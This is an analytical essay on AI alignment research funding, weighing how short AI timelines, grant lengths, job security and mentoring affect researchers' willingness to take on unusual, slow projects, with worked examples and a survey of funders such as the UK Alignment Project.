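Career concerns matter only to people who expect to have a career. In December 2025, *AI in 2025*, the editorial accompanying *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, noted that prominent commentators put artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) between 2 and 20 years away. The survey reported that the leaders of three large AI companies had given dates between mid-2027 and 2035 for the full automation of AI research. As of December 2026, the earliest of these dates is about half a year away.

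Suppose AI has a fixed chance each year of making human alignment researchers unnecessary. The table compares a 5% chance with a 20% chance. The last row is for a researcher whose chance of having to leave the field rises by ten percentage points if an unusual project fails.

| | 5% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a one-year project finishes in time | 95% | 80% |
| Chance that a three-year project finishes in time | 86% | 51% |
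| Average time until AI takes over | 20 years | 5 years |
| Average loss of career if the project fails | 2 years | 6 months |

With the higher chance, a researcher loses a quarter as much by failing, and so has much less reason to protect a reputation. But a three-year project must be worth 56% more than a one-year project to be equally attractive, up from 11%. Such expectations, which people in the field call short timelines, should therefore encourage quick unusual projects and discourage slow ones. Byrnes's work and most of the theory on the list of rare agendas are slow.

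The table exaggerates the relief for anyone on a short grant. A researcher whose money runs out next December still has at least an 80% chance of needing more, and still has to pay rent. Funders read the same forecasts and may become less patient. On the other hand, someone who expects only five more useful years may be willing to live on their retirement savings, which would let them keep working after their contract ends.

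Timelines also affect how long newcomers are willing to train. Gleave and colleagues say that learning to lead research typically takes about five years, which looks unattractive if transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) is likely to arrive by then. If it arrives in ten years, the same person would still have about five years to use the training. Readers argued about this under *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. One reader thought that nobody should wait five years to start research if transformative AI might arrive in one. Another replied that research need not be useful in every future, and that a PhD that made someone's work three times as good might be worth half of their remaining time.

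With a 20% yearly chance of replacement, these two considerations almost exactly balance. The student has a 32.8% chance of finishing five years of training in time, and three times that is 98%. With a 10% yearly chance, the result is 177%, which clearly favors the PhD. This assumes that students produce nothing useful during training, which is too pessimistic. As another reader pointed out, they spend most of their time on research and could work on safety from the start.

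Urgency can lead researchers to choose similar problems even when they don't fear for their careers. People who expect the decisive AI systems to arrive soon and resemble today's language models have a good reason to study today's language models. Urgency may also lead researchers to write less. Jacob Hilton, who now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect AI to take off within two years may feel that they can't stand around writing. With less written work to judge, evaluators will probably depend more on people they already know. Alex Altair, who was choosing members for a small theory group called Dovetail, said that it was much easier to take someone familiar than to vet a stranger. Relying on familiarity would hurt newcomers most, including those with unusual ideas.

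Some people who take the danger seriously still do slow work. When MIRI's former communications manager announced a full-time move into technical research, a reader was surprised, having understood MIRI to think that only a pause in AI development could help. The reply was that nobody wants to stop AI research forever, so people will still need a technical solution. Someone who hopes for a pause can therefore justify a slow project even if AI would soon overtake it without a pause. The former manager spent most of the first months of 2026 studying, which is hard to justify on a one-year grant, whatever the forecast for AI progress.

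### A study that could settle the question

The most practical test would use a funder's cutoff score. Suppose a panel scores applicants from 0 to 100 and funds everyone above 70. Applicants with 69 and 71 points are probably very similar, so if the share who do unusual work two years later jumps at 70, the funding is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

But comparing applicants who received a grant with those who didn't has a drawback, because people without a grant often leave alignment altogether. Suppose 100 applicants fall just above the cutoff and 100 just below. Two years later, 80 of the first group and 40 of the second still work in the field, and a quarter of those remaining in each group pursue a rare problem. Among those who stayed, the grant seems to have made no difference to how often they chose rare problems, yet it left 20 people working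 on them instead of 10. A good study would report both results, because a grant can affect how many researchers stay in the field as well as which problems they choose.

To isolate the effect of job security, the funder should pay everyone near the cutoff at the same annual rate and vary only the length of the grant. Applicants above the cutoff would get three years and those below it one year. Assigning the lengths by lottery among applicants of similar quality would be better still, and would need fewer people.

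Before the decision, each applicant would also write down, for the study team only, what they would work on if they had three guaranteed years. If these private answers were much more unusual than the proposals the panel saw, applicants must have been making their proposals more conventional to suit funders, which would be worth knowing even if the rest of the study failed. Afterwards, judges who didn't know which grant each researcher had received would estimate how many other people had been working on each problem when the project began. Other judges would rate the quality of the work, since a long grant that produced only strange, weak projects would not be a success.

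The field's small size limits what such a study could detect. If 20% of people with one-year grants do unusual work and longer grants raise this to 50%, a lottery would need about 36 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If longer grants raise it only to 35%, each group would need about 135. The MATS Residency, with at most 30 places a year, would take nine years to fill both groups, so several funders would have to pool their applicants.

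Existing records could give a faster, rougher answer. According to a reader's comment at Transformer, a £15 million grant programme at the UK's AI Security Institute could fund only half of the projects it wanted to. The unfunded half would be a natural comparison group for the funded projects, though the institute may have chosen to fund the least risky ones.

The Long-Term Future Fund's old applications may be more useful, because the fund raised its standard at the end of 2022. Applicants rated between the old standard and the new one got grants if they applied early in 2022 but not if they applied in 2023. With the applicants' consent, someone could compare what the two groups were working on three years later. Applicants who met both standards would show how much people's choices changed between those years for other reasons, such as the release of ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX. The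 comparison would still be between a grant and no grant, so it could not show the effect of a longer grant.

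## Ways to give alignment researchers more security, and what they cost

In mid-2023 the AI safety researcher Ryan Carey asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether funders should support people for more years at a time. Even people and organisations with good track records were applying for funding every year. Carey proposed grants of two to five years. Applicants and evaluators would save time and grantees could plan further ahead, but Carey thought the greatest benefit would be career security. People value security more as they get older, and grantmakers may overlook it because most of them have steady jobs.

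Carey also thought security could be cheap. Some people had applied for funding for years without being refused, and would probably return any money they didn't need. So promising them funding for longer would cost a funder very little, perhaps less than a higher salary or a better office.

### The dissent

Austin Chen of Manifund replied to Carey that job security "can be costly in hard-to-spot ways". A funder who gives $300,000 to one senior person for three years can't give the second and third years' money to a better newcomer. Many funders also don't have several years' worth of money. The Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund raised money to spend over the next year, and donors complained if they kept it longer.

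Austin Chen added that the places with the most job security, such as governments and universities with tenured professors, are the least productive per person. S.E. Montgomery, a former grantee, asked for evidence and linked to research suggesting that insecurity harms productivity and health. The tenure studies don't support a claim as broad as Chen's, since professors' output did not fall after tenure in most disciplines.

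Montgomery had moved away from grants largely for job security, and had heard other grantees complain about the lack of it. Parents and people with large mortgages may never apply for a one-year grant, so a funder that compares only its applicants won't notice that they are missing. Austin Chen favoured higher pay, but wanted funders to be free to back whoever was best the following year.

Another commenter, Aaron Scher, mostly agreed with Carey but worried that long grants keep people on projects they should drop. Scher had found that having a grant at all made switching less likely. A funder could reduce this problem by letting grantees change topic without asking.

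### What $300,000 buys

A funder with $300,000 could pay one researcher $100,000 a year for three years, or review the work after each year and give the remaining money to a newcomer if the work looked poor. In an invented example, half of the people the funder backs are good matches for their projects, and the other half produce nothing useful. After reviewing a year's work, the funder stops funding 60% of the poor matches, but also 20% of the good ones by mistake.

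With a three-year promise, the funder can expect 0.50 good years of work per year, or 1.50 in total. With annual reviews, the first year is the same. In the second year, there is a 40% chance that the original researcher was good and survived the review. There is also a 40% chance that a newcomer has the money, and half of newcomers are good, which adds 20%. That gives 0.60 good years in the second year and, by the same calculation, 0.66 in the third. The total with annual reviews is 1.76 good years, which is 0.26 more than with the three-year promise.

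That assumes each good year is useful by itself. A slow project might be worth as much as three good years if a good researcher finishes it, but nothing if the funder stops it early. The table shows the expected value of each policy, assuming any newcomers do ordinary work.

| Original researcher's project | Chance that a review ends it by mistake | Three-year promise | Annual reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
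| Ordinary | 20% | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Slow | 10% | 1.50 | 1.68 |
| Slow | 20% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Slow | 40% | 1.50 | 1.21 |

The best policy for slow work therefore depends on how often reviewers mistake it for bad work. José Luis Ricón is optimistic about this in *Fund People, not Projects V* (2021), on his blog Nintil. He can't think of a long project that nobody could have assessed along the way. He thinks people who have done similar research can tell whether a year of failed attempts was sensible, and might even worry about someone who wasn't failing enough.

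A commenter called rime was less optimistic in the discussion of Carey's proposal, arguing that some people's most effective work is hard to explain. If an idea's value is unrelated to how easy it is to explain, only a tenth of the best ideas will be among the easiest tenth to explain. Rime suggested paying motivated people a basic income for several years. Ricón is probably right about projects that resemble earlier ones, but mistakes are probably much more common for something like Steven Byrnes's work on social instincts.

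Which policy is better also depends on the researcher's record. If the original researcher has a 90% chance of being a good match, while newcomers still have a 50% chance, the promise does better even for ordinary work, by 2.70 to 2.54. The policies tie when the original researcher's chance is 75%. A sensible funder would review someone with such a good record more leniently, but then the annual application would rarely change anything, which was Carey's complaint.

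Carey conceded that one-year grants seemed fine early in a career, when people switch projects more often and on average need less security. This is reasonable for a funder choosing whom to trust, but it gives the least protection to the people with the strongest career reasons to conform. Their short track records leave them exposed to that pressure and also make funders hesitate to promise them three years of funding.

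Montgomery's point about lost applicants can also change the result. If a three-year offer attracted people with a 60% chance of being a good match, it would be worth 1.80 for ordinary work, slightly more than the 1.76 from annual reviews of less promising people.

### How a fund with one year's money could make longer promises

A fund that receives $900,000 a year can support nine people on one-year grants of $100,000. If it sets aside the full $300,000 for each three-year grant, it can support only three people in the first year, six in the second, and nine from the third year on. It must then permanently hold about one year's income in reserve. Only three grants would end each year instead of nine, so a newcomer may have to wait longer for an opening. Ricón warns that offering fewer grants could lower success rates and so lead people to submit more applications, which would use up some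 of the time that longer grants save.

Donors would have to accept the fund holding money in reserve for later years, and Manifund's grantmaking still depends on annual fundraising. According to *Manifund 2025 Regrants*, it had raised $2.25 million for that year's grants. A fund could promise money for later years without setting it aside, but grantees would then depend on its future donors. The Long-Term Future Fund's closure in 2026 shows that a fund might not last long enough to keep such a promise.

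Money is less scarce than it was in 2023. Manifund argues in *Regranting in 2026* that funding for AI safety is growing so fast that grantmakers will struggle to allocate it well. If evaluators' time is the main constraint, longer grants look better, because the fund in the example would reconsider three grants each year instead of nine. Keeping money from a possible newcomer also matters less when there is enough to fund both the newcomer and the current grantee.

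### What each kind of support protects

A multi-year grant protects a researcher from reviews until it ends. Scientists seem to like the idea, but fewer would give up funding for it. When the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, surveyed its grantees, 96% thought longer grants would help them pursue high-risk ideas. But Nintil reports that only 24% would have chosen longer grants over larger or more numerous ones, while 40% preferred more money. Many of these grantees presumably had a salary anyway, like the professors Myers and Tham surveyed.

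Ricón suggests grants that cover a whole research programme, with the next few years of funding guaranteed if the researcher delivers an agreed intermediate step. For example, a researcher might spend two years building a tool that seems unimpressive on its own, then use it for more important work. A panel that had approved the whole plan would know what the tool was for, but a new panel might not, and could reject the second half. The researcher would still have to know the steps in advance, which rules out much exploratory work.

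Austin Chen proposed grants that renew every month by default while the grantee sends updates. Legally, this offers less security than a one-year contract. But Larks, another commenter on Carey's proposal, pointed out that many people prefer a job they could lose at two weeks' notice to a one-year contract, because the job normally continues. If employees had a 95% chance of keeping their job each year and grantees had an 80% chance of renewal, 86% of employees and 51% of grantees would still have their income after three years. Monthly grants would provide security only if the funder rarely ended them, and they would need enough capable grantmakers to read the updates. Elizabeth liked the idea but thought capable grantmakers were already in short supply.

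Another suggestion in the thread was a guaranteed final payment. A funder giving $1 million for one year would automatically give $200,000 for the next. On a $100,000 stipend, the same proportion would cover about ten weeks. A payment of six months' income would cost $50,000, but if the funder renews 80% of grants and makes this payment only when it doesn't renew, the average would be $10,000 per grantee each year. The researcher could spend almost the whole grant on research and look for money afterwards. This seems to me the best value of these designs, because it protects newcomers without committing the funder to three years of work that may be poor. In Ederer and Manso's experiment, a payment on early termination restored much of the exploration that the threat of termination had removed.

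A PhD offers newcomers more time. Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* describes the Vitalik Buterin fellowship, which pays tuition and a $40,000 annual stipend for five years at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada. The stipends total $200,000, less than three years of the $100,000 grant, though tuition can add a great deal. Fellows must work on existential safety, which means preventing catastrophes that could permanently ruin humanity's future.

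Fellows also agree to donate half their gross pay to charity if they join a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI within two years of finishing. This makes the usual fallback less attractive, but it may also free fellows from choosing topics to please those employers. The institute lists papers by only a few of its 15 PhD fellows, and nearly all of those papers concern language models, so the fellowship hasn't obviously produced unusual agendas. The institute took no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme.

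Salaried affiliations give a researcher colleagues as well as an income. Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, recruits people from fields such as neuroscience and evolutionary biology. Its original announcement, *Become a PIBBSS research affiliate*, promised a "serious long-term home" but started most people on six months, with a possible extension to 12 months. According to its *Affiliate Program* page, the program pays a stipend of $6,000 to $10,000 a month and isn't actively enrolling anyone. The MATS Residency allows up to two years.

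A permanent academic post lasts longer than the other options but also takes longer to get, since it follows years of probation. A donor would need $3.75 million to endow a salary of $150,000 at a 4% annual payout, enough for twelve of the three-year grants. A donor who expects AI to replace human researchers soon would be paying mostly for years when the post is no longer needed.

| Design | Who offers it in 2026 | Length | What the holder must show | Main protection |
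|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year grant | The UK's Alignment Project, for its longest awards | Up to 2 years | Progress against milestones | Time for slow work |
| Monthly grant that renews by default | No known alignment funder | Open-ended | Regular updates | No yearly application |
| Guaranteed final payment | No known alignment funder; Howard Hughes in biomedicine | 10 weeks to 6 months in the examples; 2 years at Howard Hughes | Nothing further | Time to find other income |
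| PhD fellowship | Future of Life Institute, for existing fellows | 5 years | Safety research, and progress on the degree | Time to learn and change direction |
| Salaried affiliation | MATS; Principles of Intelligence, for existing affiliates | 6 to 24 months | Expertise and a promising direction | Income and colleagues |
| Permanent academic post | Universities | Until retirement | A strong record during probation | Salary, but not research costs |

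### The Alignment Project and other large funds

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026, when it announced the first 60 awards, the total had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 42 countries and that 101 reached the second stage. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024.

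OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about a fifth of the £27 million. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that today's main methods may stop working as AI advances, so the field needs "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" outside the laboratories. OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects are selected.

Some of the chosen topics are unusual for alignment. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, and how a system's behaviour depends on what it remembers or forgets. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. A third award went to Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero. UK AISI picked these three to illustrate the range of projects, so they may not be typical, but all three involve people who were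 well established before they applied. The fund may bring unusual ideas into alignment by paying people who already have job security to work on it, rather than by making people without job security bolder.

The awards are short. Most projects should last 6 to 24 months, with a default of one year, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. For projects the institute funds directly, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months. Universities can use the money to hire postdocs, but the award does not pay those postdocs after the project ends.

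The formal eligibility rules in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* require an academic institution, nonprofit or company. The lead applicant needs an employment contract with that organisation for the whole grant, which excludes most PhD students from leading a project. Individuals without an institution can still apply, and UK AISI says it will usually pair them with an organisation that can receive and manage the grant. Applicants who can't show that they have successfully delivered relevant work are less likely to get a grant.

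The payment terms suit a university better than a person living on savings. The fund normally pays monthly for work already done, if the grantee reports on milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. If a project can't be completed, funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back. A researcher who moves to another university loses the grant agreement. Proposals must be original, feasible and promise "clear, tangible outputs", so a researcher whose question may take a year to formulate would have trouble getting funded.

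Grantees also cannot count on a second award. UK AISI said in February that applications for the next round would open in the summer, but its later notice in *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The institute still expects to run other academic grant programmes.

Other new funds also give mainly through institutions. UK AISI's *Grants* page describes a separate Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers at universities and nonprofits. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the universities of Illinois and Toronto among the grantees of the AI Safety Fund, a collaboration of more than $10 million between AI developers and philanthropists. Manifund does fund some people outside institutions, and argues in *Why self-fund your regranting* that many of the best small grants go to recipients that aren't registered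 charities, such as independent researchers. But the $2.25 million it had raised for 2025 is about a sixteenth of the Alignment Project's total.

### Whether money works without mentors

Ryan Kidd of MATS was unsure about long stipends for newcomers without mentors. This is hard to judge from famous cases such as the physicist Max Planck's, which supports good mentoring as much as long grants. Advocates of patient funding note that Planck took about 20 years to reach the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts. But Nintil points out that he published other work in the meantime and had strong support from Hermann von Helmholtz, the most powerful scientist in Germany. Planck became a professor in Berlin at 30.

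Alignment researchers' accounts are mixed too. Working without a mentor suited John Wentworth, who already had work experience and ideas from other sciences. It did not suit Moehn, who left the field. The objection therefore seems strongest for people with little research experience, who are also the most likely to be on short grants.

Mentors needn't cost much. If a funder spent $30,000 of the $300,000 on advice from experienced researchers, the rest would pay for about 32 months of research instead of 36. For ordinary work, the advice would be worth the lost time if it raised the chance of a good match from 50% to more than about 56%. Finding suitable mentors is harder than paying them, especially for a problem that hardly anyone else studies.

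A mentor can also bring back the pressure that a longer grant removes. Applicants for the Future of Life Institute's postdoctoral fellowship need someone at the host institution, typically a professor, to commit in writing to supporting their research, according to Harvard's *Future of Life Institute* page. This guarantees some guidance but excludes anyone who can't find a mentor willing to support their idea. The *AIAF Fellowship 2026* focuses on neglected approaches and gives its teams daily support from a research manager, but it lasts eight weeks and its own staff provide the research direction. Its fellows may work on something rare in the field while still conforming closely to what their hosts want.

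The Alignment Project partly separates advising applicants from assessing them. A UK AISI researcher helps shortlisted applicants improve their proposals but does not sit on the panel that assesses them. A funder could do the same when grants come up for renewal. A grantee could then tell a mentor eight months in that the main idea had failed, and ask what to try next, without telling the person who decides on next year's income.
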